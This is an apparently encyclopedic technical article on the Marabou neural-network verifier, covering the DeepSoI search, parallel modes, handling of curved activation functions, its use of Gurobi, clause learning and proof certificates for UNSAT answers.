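| Case splits with plain linear programs | 463 |
| One mixed-integer program for the whole query | 673 |
| DeepSoI with the same splitting rule as the plain linear programs | 711 |
| DeepSoI with the new splitting rule | 730 |

Comparing the first and third rows is the fairest test of DeepSoI itself, because both methods started with the same bounds and used the same splitting rule. DeepSoI solved 248 more queries, an increase of more than half. The gain varied widely between networks. On one of the taxiway networks, the number of solved queries rose from 2 to 70 out of 90. On the two traffic-sign networks, plain linear programs solved all 180 queries and DeepSoI solved 179. The new splitting rule raised the total number of solved queries by only 19.

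The team also tested a simpler strategy in place of randomly accepting worse swaps. It moves to a neighbour with a lower value of the cost function if there is one, and otherwise moves at random. With the new splitting rule, this strategy solved 721 queries, nine fewer than DeepSoI's usual method, so most of the benefit seems to come from the cost function rather than the exact search method.

DeepSoI spends more time at each point in the search, which is not always worthwhile. The verifier ERAN solved more queries than DeepSoI when the time limit was under about 30 seconds, but fewer with longer limits. With two threads each, a combination of DeepSoI's two splitting rules did especially well on satisfiable queries, as expected from a method that searches for counterexamples.

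None of these tests included the Reluplex procedure. In the 2024 paper, Wu and colleagues write that DeepSoI consistently outperforms Reluplex, but they give no separate figures. Their timing experiment compares version 2.0 with an early version, so the result also reflects the faster simplex engine and the new bound analyses. The case for replacing Reluplex therefore rests on DeepSoI's large gain over plain linear programs and its guarantee of eventually finding a counterexample, which Reluplex's repairs lack. The 2022 results also depended on Gurobi, whereas Marabou uses its own simplex engine unless the user adds Gurobi.

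### Two ways to use several processors

One of Marabou 2.0's two parallel modes is split-and-conquer, the new name for the divide-and-conquer mode from 2019. By default, it divides the query by splitting the input region if the network has at most ten inputs, and by splitting piecewise-linear constraints if it has more.

Users can divide the query before the search begins so that cores don't sit idle at the start. According to the *Marabou* README, `--initial-divides=4` creates 2^4 = 16 parts, enough to give sixteen threads work immediately.

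The second mode, portfolio mode, is new. Every thread works on the complete query with a different random seed. DeepSoI makes random choices, so the threads try different swaps and may split different ReLUs. The option `--num-workers=4` starts four threads. The README recommends this mode for smaller numbers of threads.

Portfolio mode most clearly helps with satisfiable queries, where only one thread needs to find a solution. For an UNSAT query, each thread has to refute the whole search tree by itself, so extra threads help only if one of them happens to choose better splits. Split-and-conquer mode instead divides the work among the threads. In 2024, the developers were also working on portfolios whose threads differ in more than their random seeds.

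### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid computes 1/(1 + e^(−b)) and rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Tanh has a similar shape but rises from −1 to 1. The 2019 version did not support either function because it relied on finitely many linear cases, and both functions are curved.

Version 2.0 handles both functions in a separate module. The module uses incremental linearization, which starts with a rough approximation made of straight lines and refines it only where it allows a spurious solution. This is a form of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR).

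Suppose the input b of a sigmoid lies between 0 and 4. The curve bends downwards over this range, so it lies above the straight line between its end points, (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.982). The approximation can therefore require f ≥ 0.5 + 0.1205b. If the solver returns b = 2 and f = 0.75, the solution is spurious because it satisfies this inequality but the sigmoid of 2 is 0.881.

The module can then replace the line with two shorter ones that meet at (2, 0.881). The lower limit at b = 2 is now 0.881, which excludes the spurious point. Which line applies depends on whether b is below or above 2, so the refined constraint is piecewise linear and the SMT solver can split on it.

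A spurious point above the curve is easier to exclude. If the solver returns b = 2 and f = 0.95, the tangent at b = 2 gives the linear inequality f ≤ 0.881 + 0.105(b − 2), which holds for all b from 0 to 4.

As with the triangle relaxation, if the approximation has no solution, the original query has none either. If it has a solution, the module checks whether the solution fits the real curve and refines the approximation if it does not. Each round makes the approximation more precise, but no finite set of lines can match a curve exactly. The argument that guarantees an answer for ReLU networks relies on a finite number of cases, so it no longer applies.

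### Which constraints each module supports

Version 2.0 supports twelve types of constraint, up from two in the first version. The developers kept the 2019 interface for piecewise-linear constraints and added a second one for functions that do not split into finitely many linear cases.

The preprocessor, the network-level reasoner and the connection to Gurobi handle all twelve. Support in the other modules varies:

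| Constraints | Case splits in the SMT solver | Refinement module | Proofs of UNSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, max, absolute value, sign, disjunction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Round, clip | Yes | No | No |
| Sigmoid, tanh | No | Yes | No |
| Softmax, bilinear | No | No | No |

A disjunction requires at least one of several groups of linear constraints to hold, so it can express the "or" in a property. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and a bilinear constraint multiplies two variables.

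The softmax and bilinear constraints in the last row have the weakest support. Marabou can calculate bounds for them and replace them with a relaxation, which is sometimes enough to prove a property. But if the relaxation has a spurious solution, Marabou cannot split these constraints into exact cases or use the refinement module on them. This limits what it can do with transformers, the networks behind current language models, because softmax and multiplication are central to them.

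### The plans from 2024

When Wu and colleagues described version 2.0, they were already adding conflict-driven clause learning and planned to support incremental solving and graphics processors (GPUs). By late 2026, researchers had built clause learning and part of the support for incremental solving, but mainly as research extensions.

Clause learning records which ReLU states made a branch fail. Suppose the solver has split 20 ReLUs and reaches a contradiction that depends only on ReLU 3 being active and ReLU 7 being inactive. Reluplex could already jump back over the splits that didn't contribute to the contradiction. A solver with clause learning also stores the combination and avoids it for the rest of the search, whatever states the other 18 ReLUs have.

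In *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) combined Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL to build a separate verifier called PICID. It solved unsatisfiable queries 2.3 to 5 times faster on average than a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format, but its results on satisfiable queries were mixed. Unlike Marabou, PICID handles only ReLU networks, and users must split a property that contains "or" into separate queries.

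Incremental solving reuses work from one query in the next. The 2024 plan was to let users add constraints to a query, solve it, remove the constraints and continue. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, which also uses Marabou and CaDiCaL. It stores contradictory combinations of ReLU states from earlier queries and uses them to skip parts of later searches.

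Reusing a result from an earlier query is safe only if the new query is at least as strict. Suppose a user tries several noise limits to find how much noise an image classifier can tolerate. A combination of ReLU states that is impossible with noise up to 0.05 is also impossible with noise up to 0.03, because the larger region contains every input in the smaller one. The combination may be possible with noise up to 0.08, so a query with that limit cannot reuse the result.

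Elsaleh and colleagues tested this search for a noise limit on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images for which the search finished within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. In a second test, Marabou repeatedly divided the input regions of queries about a spacecraft controller and, for each part, reused the contradictions found in the region it came from. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds across 491 of the 680 queries. The team left out the other 189 because they needed no division and so could not benefit.

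The third test was to find small sets of pixels that are enough to determine a classifier's answer. Reuse barely reduced the average size of the final sets, from 849 pixels to 844, although the method usually reached small sets sooner. So the benefit depends on how often a task produces stricter versions of a query Marabou has already searched.

Neither extension seems to have become a standard feature of Marabou. Elsaleh and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that current verifiers start each query from scratch. Isac's July 2026 tutorial presents options for split-and-conquer, branching heuristics and proofs, but none for clause learning or incremental solving.

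GPU support has been planned even longer, since Wu, Zeljić and colleagues named it as a future direction in 2022. The natural place for it is the network-level reasoner, whose analyses are largely matrix arithmetic. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) still lists Marabou as a CPU tool, and Marabou's team entered the same version of the code as in 2023. Isac's tutorial does not mention GPUs, and PICID's experiments ran on CPUs, so the plan appears to be unfulfilled.

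## What does Marabou use Gurobi for?

Gurobi is a commercial optimiser. It solves linear programs and mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), in which some variables must be whole numbers. Marabou can use it for three tasks:

| Task | What Marabou sends to the solver | In use by |
|---|---|---|
| Bound tightening | An optimisation problem for each bound | 2020 |
| DeepSoI search | The linear programs that arise during the search | 2022 |
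| MILP mode | The whole query, after preprocessing | 2024 |

Every Reluplex run depended on GLPK, whereas Gurobi is optional. Marabou still has its own simplex core and uses it by default.

### Why an outside solver became useful again

The team had dropped GLPK because exchanging data with it was slow and an off-the-shelf solver was too inflexible. Both problems came from the Reluplex procedure, which alternated between simplex steps and ReLU repairs and needed access to the solver's internal state. DeepSoI only needs the solver to minimise a linear program's objective and return a solution and its objective value, which any LP solver can do.

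DeepSoI also removes the difficulty with corners. In the earlier example, which requires y to be between 0.4 and 0.6 in the two-ReLU network, no corner was a correct solution. DeepSoI's linear program also includes the triangle relaxation, which connects each ReLU's output to its input. If the search treats the first ReLU as active and the second as inactive, the cost is (f1 − b1) + f2. The solver can reach the minimum cost of 0 at a corner that is a true solution, for example x = 0.4, f1 = 0.4 and f2 = 0.

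### Tightening bounds one at a time

Optimisation-based bound tightening came from MIPVerify, a verifier that turns the whole network into a MILP. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a modified version in Marabou. The solver works through the network layer by layer, and the results for one layer help to narrow the bounds for the next.

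Suppose a further ReLU in the two-ReLU network receives s − 0.6, where s = y − x. The default DeepPoly analysis limits s to at most 1, so the ReLU's input could be as high as 0.4 and its state is undecided. A linear program lowers the limit on s to 0.5. The input is then at most −0.1, so the ReLU is inactive and needs no case split. If the ReLU received s − 0.3 instead, the linear program would only limit its input to 0.2, leaving its state undecided. The MILP version encodes the ReLUs exactly, so it would find that the true maximum of s is 0 and that this ReLU is also inactive.

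Tightening bounds this precisely takes time. Strong and colleagues tightened the lower and upper bounds on both the input and the output of each ReLU, which requires up to 1,200 optimisation problems for an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs. They allowed one second for each problem. A MILP solver that runs out of time can still return a valid bound, though a looser one. For many of their ACAS Xu queries, preprocessing took about 900 seconds and the search afterwards was quick.

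These passes do not always help. In the DeepSoI experiments, Wu and colleagues left them out of their MILP baseline because the passes made its results worse.

### A ReLU as a MILP

In MILP mode, which the option `--milp` selects, Marabou simplifies the query, runs its network analysis once and hands everything to Gurobi. Each undecided ReLU needs a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If b lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, the usual encoding of f = ReLU(b) is:

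- f ≥ 0
- f ≥ b
- f ≤ uδ
- f ≤ b − l(1 − δ)

When δ = 1, the last inequality becomes f ≤ b. Together with f ≥ b, this gives f = b, the active case. When δ = 0, the third inequality becomes f ≤ 0, so f = 0 and b ≤ 0, the inactive case.

In query B, both ReLUs have inputs between −1 and 1, so the MILP is:

- f1 ≥ 0, f1 ≥ x, f1 ≤ δ1, f1 ≤ x + 1 − δ1
- f2 ≥ 0, f2 ≥ −x, f2 ≤ δ2, f2 ≤ −x + 1 − δ2
- f1 − f2 ≥ x + 0.25
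- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, with δ1 and δ2 each 0 or 1

A MILP solver usually starts by letting δ take any value from 0 to 1. The two inequalities that contain δ then amount to

f/u ≤ δ ≤ (b − l − f)/(−l)

Such a δ exists exactly when f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l), which is the third side of the triangle. The relaxed MILP is therefore the same triangle relaxation that DeepSoI uses. For query B, it allows the same spurious solution as before, x = 0, f1 = 0.25 and f2 = 0, with δ1 = 0.5 and δ2 = 0.

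Since δ1 is not a whole number, the solver tries both of its values. These are the same two cases that Marabou's own search would examine, and both fail for the same reasons, so the query is UNSAT.

Between splits, Marabou reruns its network analysis with the latest bounds. Gurobi has no information about the network's layers, but it uses general MILP techniques such as cutting planes, which are added inequalities that exclude fractional solutions but keep every whole-number solution.

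Wide bounds weaken the encoding, as in the 2017 comparison between Reluplex and Gurobi. If the only known bounds on b were −1,000 and 1,000, the relaxation would allow f to be as large as 500 at b = 0, instead of 0.5.

### Constraints that Gurobi receives only in relaxed form

According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou can encode piecewise-linear constraints exactly or as a relaxation, but can only relax other non-linear constraints, such as sigmoid, tanh, softmax and the product of two variables.

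For a product z = vw with v and w between 0 and 1, the usual relaxation is z ≥ 0, z ≥ v + w − 1, z ≤ v and z ≤ w. At v = w = 0.5, it allows any z from 0 to 0.5, although the true product is 0.25. No choice of 0/1 variables in the MILP can correct such a spurious solution.

Even the exact encoding depends on numerical tolerances. In the DeepSoI experiments, Wu and colleagues let a 0/1 variable differ from a whole number by up to 10⁻⁸. A δ of 10⁻⁸ then counts as 0, but the inequality f ≤ uδ lets an inactive ReLU output up to u × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.00001 when u = 1,000. Even so, the configurations in their main comparison never gave contradictory answers.

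### Gurobi's MILP search and Marabou's own search

The MILP mode exists because each search solves queries that the other cannot finish in time. In the DeepSoI experiments, the MILP baseline and DeepSoI started from the same DeepPoly bounds. The table shows how many of 90 queries each solved within an hour on nine of the eleven networks, with DeepSoI using its new splitting rule.

| Network | ReLUs | MILP | DeepSoI |
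|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | 512 | 77 | 70 |
| Digits, medium | 1,024 | 29 | 31 |
| Digits, large | 1,536 | 23 | 35 |
| Taxiway 1 | 688 | 90 | 89 |
| Taxiway 2 | 2,048 | 40 | 71 |
| Taxiway 3 | 2,752 | 89 | 88 |
| Photographs, base | 1,226 | 76 | 73 |
| Photographs, wide | 4,804 | 38 | 42 |
| Photographs, deep | 5,196 | 30 | 51 |

The MILP search did slightly better on the smallest network of each type, and DeepSoI usually did better on larger ones, although Taxiway 3 is an exception. Both methods solved every query on the two traffic-sign networks. On the smaller network, the MILP search took 2,541 seconds in total and DeepSoI took 15,238. On the larger one, the MILP search took 23,613 seconds and DeepSoI took 10,426.

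These totals do not show whether the two methods solved the same queries. Strong and colleagues counted the overlap in an earlier experiment with a different kind of problem. Their extension of Marabou, MarabouOpt, finds the largest value of an output, or the smallest change to an input that causes a mistake. It keeps the best solution found so far and skips a branch if the relaxed linear program shows that the branch cannot contain a better one. For instance, if it is maximizing an output and has found a solution with value 9, it can skip a branch whose upper limit is 7.

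They compared MarabouOpt with MIPVerify on 785 problems, with two hours for each:

| Problem | Total | Solved by MIPVerify | Solved by MarabouOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest harmful change, digits | 200 | 61 | 14 |
| Smallest harmful change, ACAS Xu | 225 | 138 | 174 |
| Largest output, taxiway | 180 | 180 | 126 |
| Largest output difference, ACAS Xu | 180 | 90 | 97 |

Of the 522 problems that at least one method solved, 86 were solved only by MIPVerify, 36 only by MarabouOpt, and three only by a third method, which ran ordinary Marabou queries in a binary search. Together, MIPVerify and MarabouOpt solved over 99% of the 522.

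This is good evidence for offering both kinds of search, but it doesn't measure the current MILP mode. MIPVerify is a separate program with its own preprocessing, and MarabouOpt used the older Reluplex procedure.

### Marabou's simplex core and Gurobi

It is less clear how much Gurobi speeds up DeepSoI's linear programs. Marabou's README recommends Gurobi for the best speed, and Wu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that an external solver can be more efficient, but neither gives a direct measurement.

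Two tests in the DeepSoI paper allow a rough comparison between Gurobi and Marabou's built-in simplex core. Both drew queries in the same way for the small digit network and the first taxiway network, and both let DeepSoI reject two swaps before splitting. DeepSoI solved 289 of 360 queries (80%) with the simplex core, and 146 or 159 of 180 (81% or 88%) with Gurobi, depending on the splitting rule. The simplex run used a fixed splitting order, so some of the difference may come from the order and not the solver. Still, the simplex core does not seem far behind on these two networks.

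It also has the advantage of deriving new bounds from the tableau while it solves a linear program, and keeping them for later. Wu and colleagues tested this by changing how many swaps DeepSoI could reject before splitting. Raising the limit from one to three cut the average number of search states on UNSAT queries from 12,948 to 6,122, and the average time from 98 to 84 seconds. With a limit of six, the average time rose to 188 seconds.

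Wu and colleagues attributed the improvement to the bounds that simplex derived as it ran, some of which DeepPoly had evidently not found. They suggested that a solver like Gurobi could also benefit from accumulating and reusing bounds this way.

The paper's appendix compares DeepSoI with Marabou's Reluplex procedure. DeepSoI solved 730 of the 990 queries and Reluplex solved 263, including none on two of the taxiway networks. The result supports the change of default procedure, but it is little evidence of Gurobi's effect, because the search method changed as well. The 2024 speed test of Marabou 2.0 used no external solver, so the measured gains do not depend on Gurobi.

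### Licence, installation and lost features

Marabou is open source, but Gurobi is a closed-source commercial product that requires a licence, according to JuMP's *Gurobi.jl*, a package that connects Gurobi to the Julia programming language. Academics can get a licence free, while companies generally have to pay. The Reluplex team could modify GLPK's code, but Marabou's developers can use only the functions that Gurobi provides.

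Unlike Marabou, MIPVerify works with any optimiser supported by JuMP, Julia's optimisation library. The recommended choices are Gurobi and the free solver HiGHS. According to its README, Marabou uses Gurobi "for now", but the 2024 paper still describes an interface only to Gurobi.

Adding Gurobi also makes installation harder. The build does not download it automatically, as it does Marabou's other libraries, so users need to obtain the licence and the software themselves. The older README gives steps for Gurobi 9.5.1 on Linux, which include recompiling Gurobi's C++ library to avoid a compatibility problem. After that, the user compiles Marabou from its build folder:

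```
cmake .. -DENABLE_GUROBI=ON
cmake --build .
```

If the environment variable `GUROBI_HOME` does not point to the Gurobi installation, the first command also needs `-DGUROBI_DIR=` followed by the installation path. Isac's 2026 tutorial leaves Gurobi out and uses either pip or the ordinary build.

Marabou also does not produce proofs of UNSAT answers in MILP mode. It builds a proof by recording the steps of its own solver, and it has no such record of Gurobi's search.

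### Other libraries since 2024

The main outside solver in Marabou research since 2024 is the SAT solver CaDiCaL. In the incremental version by Elsaleh and colleagues, CaDiCaL checks the current ReLU states against stored contradictions after each round of bound tightening, and can then rule out the branch or fix the states of more ReLUs. When searching for safe noise limits on handwritten digits, Marabou recorded an average of 107 contradictions per image, which ruled out a branch or fixed a ReLU about eight times.

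Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) give CaDiCaL a larger role in *PICID*, where it manages the search and calls Marabou to check the arithmetic. The two communicate through IPASIR-UP, a general interface for SAT solvers, so developers could replace CaDiCaL with another solver that supports the interface. PICID uses GMP, a library for arithmetic with as many digits as needed, only to convert Marabou's proofs into a standard format.

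## How can an answer of "no counterexample" be checked?

A user can check a SAT answer by running its counterexample through the network, but an UNSAT answer comes with no such input. Trusting it requires thousands of lines of solver code to be correct and floating-point arithmetic to stay accurate through what may be millions of steps. If rounding moves a single bound slightly too far, the solver can discard the part of the search space that contains the only counterexample.

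### Wrong answers and numerical failures

One benchmark in the 2023 verification competition consisted of vision transformers, which apply the design of language models to images. Marabou's team reported that every property in it held, and no other entrant found a counterexample to any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the result was later found to be unsound because of problems with Marabou's use of an external solver.

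The competition compares tools with one another, so a wrong UNSAT answer is normally discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues therefore built test networks with planted counterexamples. For each counterexample, they chose a random point close to an ordinary example and trained the network to misclassify it by a narrow margin. They also trained the network to resist the usual attacks, so that a verifier could not find the point with a quick search and had to start its proof. The benchmark contains 206 such counterexamples in 26 networks, mixed with ordinary queries so that developers cannot assume every property fails. It exposed bugs in Marabou and two other verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

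Marabou's developers have worked on two remedies. One is DelBugV, a debugging tool by Elsaleh and Katz that reduces a network on which a verifier fails to a small part that still triggers the failure, but it helps only once somebody has a failing case. The other is to have Marabou produce a proof, or certificate, with each UNSAT answer, which a much simpler program can then check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues described this method in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) and knew of no other neural network verifier that produced such proofs.

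### Refuting a linear program with one sum

The certificates use Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities. Write a linear program as AV = 0 with bounds l ≤ V ≤ u. According to the lemma, exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some V within the bounds satisfies all the equations.
- There is a list of multipliers w, one for each equation, such that wᵀAV is negative for every V within the bounds.

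The second statement rules out the first, because any solution would make AV zero, and wᵀAV with it. The list w is therefore a proof that the linear program has no solution. To check it, a program multiplies each equation by its number in w and adds them all up. If cⱼ is the resulting coefficient of the variable vⱼ, the largest value the sum can take is

Σ cⱼuⱼ (over positive cⱼ) + Σ cⱼlⱼ (over negative cⱼ)

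and the check succeeds if this number is below zero.

Query B requires s = y − x to be at least 0.25 in the two-ReLU network. With the auxiliary variables a1 and a2, which are never negative, it has six equations:

1. x − b1 = 0
2. x + b2 = 0
3. f1 − f2 − y = 0
4. b1 + a1 − f1 = 0
5. f2 − b2 − a2 = 0
6. y − x − s = 0

One case split on the first ReLU settles the query, and each case needs one sum:

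| Case | Bound from the split | Equations to add | Result | Largest value of the left side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | a1 ≤ 0 | 1, 3, 4 and 6 | a1 − f2 − s = 0 | 0 − 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| Inactive | f1 ≤ 0 | 2, 3, 5 and 6 | f1 − a2 − s = 0 | 0 − 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |

The certificate stores only the multipliers, which are (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1) for the active case and (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1) for the inactive one.

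The split is necessary because without it a1 can be as large as 2, and the first sum could then reach 2 − 0 − 0.25 = 1.75, which is not a contradiction.

Marabou needs little extra computation to get the multipliers, because every row of the simplex tableau is a combination of the original equations and the solver only has to record which combination. When a row shows that some variable can never return to its permitted range, the multipliers for that row give the proof. A rounding error may produce wrong multipliers, but they fail the check because the checker starts again from the original equations.

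### The proof tree and its lemmas

A complete certificate is a tree with the same shape as the search. Each inner node records a case split, and each leaf holds the multipliers that prove its linear program has no solution. For query B, the tree has a root and two leaves.

The checker first confirms that the root matches the query. It then walks through the tree, updating the bounds. At each split it confirms that the branches cover all the cases of one activation constraint, and at each leaf it computes the sum. The checker never divides, which makes it less sensitive to rounding than the solver.

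Bound tightening complicates this, because the solver can derive many thousands of bounds in one run, most of which are not used in the final contradiction. Storing a separate proof for each would use too much memory. For bounds that follow from linear equations, Marabou keeps only two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its current upper bound and one for its current lower bound. Each list gives a derivation of the bound directly from the starting bounds, however many steps the solver took to reach it.

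In query B, for example, equations 3 and 6 give x ≤ 0.75, and equation 1 then gives b1 ≤ 0.75. Marabou combines these two steps by adding equations 1, 3 and 6, which gives b1 = f1 − f2 − s. It stores the multipliers (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1), which are enough to prove the bound.

The next step is to conclude that f1 ≤ 0.75, because a ReLU whose input is at most 0.75 cannot output more than that. No sum of equations can prove this, since it depends on the ReLU itself. Marabou therefore stores it as a lemma with three parts:

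- the bound that caused it, b1 ≤ 0.75, with its multipliers
- the rule that links the two bounds
- the new bound, f1 ≤ 0.75

The checker has a fixed list of permitted rules. After accepting the lemma, it treats f1 ≤ 0.75 like any other bound of the query in that node and every node below it.

Certificates can be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that their size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A better format is unlikely to remove this problem entirely, because if every UNSAT query had a certificate of manageable size, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists believe to be false.

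### Certificates for the aircraft networks

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu queries, four properties on each of the 45 networks. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of the queries, and the certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves in total.

The checker the team wrote for Marabou accepted more than 99.99% of these leaves, all but 77. It accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 queries. Most of the other 16 had a few failures, but one had many, perhaps because its equations contain very small coefficients.

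A leaf can fail the check because the solver's answer is wrong or because only the multipliers are inaccurate. To find out which, the team passed each of the 77 linear problems to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic. It found each one UNSAT in less than 20 seconds, which confirmed Marabou's 113 answers. SMT solvers are far too slow to verify these networks from the start, but the case splits have simplified most of the problem by the time it reaches a leaf.

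Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than solving the query. The 5.7% probably understates the slowdown for users, because for these experiments the team switched off the bound-tightening methods in Marabou that it had not yet adapted to record proofs. The figure apparently leaves out the time those methods would have saved.

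### A checker with its own proof

Marabou's checker is shorter and simpler than its solver, but it is still ordinary code that could contain mistakes. A group led by Remi Desmartin of Heriot-Watt University and Omri Isac wrote a second checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover that lets a programmer write a function and then prove theorems about it. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) is the first report on this work.

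The central theorem is that if the checker accepts a list of multipliers, no values within the bounds satisfy the equations. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) proves this theorem for a checker that calculates with exact numbers, but leaves a proof for the complete checker to future work. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) reports a full proof that the checker is correct.

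Exact arithmetic makes the Imandra checker slow. In the 2024 experiments it took about 106 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for Marabou's own checker. It also doesn't support some of Marabou's basic optimisations, so Marabou has to run without them to produce proofs that Imandra can check. For now, these limitations restrict the strongest guarantee to small networks.

### Smaller proofs

Much of a certificate is unnecessary because Marabou stores each lemma when it derives it, whether or not the final proof uses it. For example, neither case in query B needs the lemma f1 ≤ 0.75. The active case uses bounds on a1, f2 and s, and the inactive case uses the bound f1 ≤ 0 from the split.

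*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove lemmas that the proof doesn't use while the search is still running. Whenever Marabou refutes a leaf, it marks the lemmas that established the bounds in the sum that refutes it. It then marks the lemmas used to prove those, and so on back to the query. When the search finishes a branch, Marabou deletes the branch's unmarked lemmas.

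A second step removes lemmas that a proof uses but does not need. Suppose a leaf's sum is at most −2, and one lemma contributes −1 by lowering a variable's upper bound from 1 to 0. With the old bound, the sum would still be at most −1, so the lemma is unnecessary at that leaf. The program removes as many lemmas as it can while the sum remains negative. One version removes the lemmas with the smallest contributions first. Another starts with the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas, since removing one of those may make many more unnecessary.

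The table compares the original certificates with those from the second version. Size is the number of lists of multipliers in the certificate, counting those for both lemmas and leaves. All figures are averages over queries that every tested method solved.

| Test set | Size, before → after | Solving time (s), before → after | Checking time (s), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 266 → 288 | 66.4 → 8.2 |
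| Control certificates (CERSYVE) | 163,592 → 51,493 | 87 → 105 | 13.8 → 2.8 |
| Handwritten digits (CORA) | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,278 → 1,406 | 1,633 → 365 |
| Wine types (MaxLeaky) | 55,343 → 34,847 | 60.9 → 60.0 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.32 → 0.11 |
| Text robustness (SafeNLP) | 55,067 → 10,063 | 14.7 → 15.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

Checking is not always the cheap part. On the digit networks, it originally took longer than solving the query.

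The memory savings matter more than the time savings. With a 16 GB limit, the original proof mode ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. Deleting unmarked lemmas alone prevented all 57 failures and raised the number of UNSAT answers from 82 to 107. The second step made the certificates smaller still but reduced the number of queries solved, because its extra records take up memory and time. On the wine network, where the certificates shrank least, all the new versions solved slightly fewer queries than the original.

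### Clause learning from proofs

The same analysis supplies the clauses for PICID, the verifier that combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. Clause learning requires identifying which ReLU states caused a contradiction, and the leaf's proof contains this information.

Suppose query B belonged to a larger problem, and the solver had split on a third ReLU before the first. When it refutes the case in which the first and third ReLUs are both active, the sum is still a1 − f2 − s. The bound a1 ≤ 0 comes from the decision to make the first ReLU active, while f2 ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0.25 come from the query. None of these bounds depends on the third ReLU, so PICID derives that the first ReLU cannot be active in any solution. When it later tries the case in which the third ReLU is inactive, it does not have to refute an active first ReLU again.

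If the sum relies on a lemma, PICID traces the lemma's proof in the same way and adds any decisions it finds. Removing unnecessary lemmas first tends to make the learned clause shorter, and a shorter clause rules out more of the search space. Some earlier verifiers also shortened their clauses, but by solving additional linear programs.

PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so an independent program called Carcara can check them. Alethe requires a multiplier for each bound as well as for each equation. For the active case of query B, the proof adds the three bounds to the equation:

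(a1 − f2 − s) + (0 − a1) + (f2 − 0) + (s − 0.25) = −0.25

The first bracket is zero and the other three cannot be negative, yet the total is −0.25. Carcara has no correctness proof, but it uses exact arithmetic and has much less code than PICID. Other software can translate Alethe proofs for use in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL.

Marabou tests each list of multipliers before writing it. If the test fails, PICID leaves a "hole" in the proof, a marked step that an outside solver would have to settle. In the single-threaded experiments of Isac and colleagues, PICID produced 504 proofs on four test sets. Carcara accepted 500 in full, two had holes, and two were invalid.

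One of the proofs with holes was for a wrong answer. PICID reported UNSAT on a query about a neural network that certifies the safety of a control system, although Marabou had found a counterexample. The holes marked the branches where the mistake could have occurred. Without a proof, only the disagreement between the two programs would have shown that something was wrong.

The results on the 180 ACAS Xu queries, each allowed 90 minutes, show the overhead of detailed proofs. NeuralSAT, which also produces proofs, relies more on faster bound calculations.

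| Verifier | UNSAT answers | Proofs accepted in full | Average solving time for UNSAT answers (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou with Alethe proofs | 82 | 82 | 522 |
| PICID, one thread | 95 | 94 | 631 |
| PICID, 16 cores | 110 | 98 | 618 |
| NeuralSAT | 135 | 58 | 76 |

The solving times are only roughly comparable because they cover different sets of queries. NeuralSAT solved more queries, and faster, but it gave no proof for 55 of its answers, and checking ran out of time or memory on another 22. Its proofs also leave more work to the checker, which repeatedly calls a MILP solver that itself uses floating-point numbers.

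### What proof mode does not cover

Marabou's proof mode supports most piecewise-linear constraints, but not curved functions such as softmax, nor Gurobi's search in MILP mode. So a certificate could not have prevented the errors on the vision transformers, which use softmax and for which Marabou relied on an external solver.

Marabou's proofs also don't yet cover the newer bound analyses. For a method such as DeepPoly, a proof would have to justify the linear bounds on every activation function. The proof-minimisation and PICID papers both list support for such methods as future work. Until then, a user who wants a certificate has to give up some of Marabou's speed.

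Preprocessing also takes place before the proof begins. If the preprocessor wrongly narrows a bound, the certificate can be a correct proof about the wrong query. If the preprocessor settles the query by itself, there is no certificate. This happened with 54 of the 558 UNSAT answers in PICID's single-threaded experiments.

Even a complete certificate would cover only the equations that Marabou received. It could not show that Marabou read the ONNX file correctly, or that the file contains the same network as the finished product.

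The deployed network's own rounding is harder to deal with. Isac and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers assume an ideal mathematical version of the network, whereas real hardware rounds after almost every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that the rounded result depends on the number format and the order of operations, so the same network can give different outputs on different machines.

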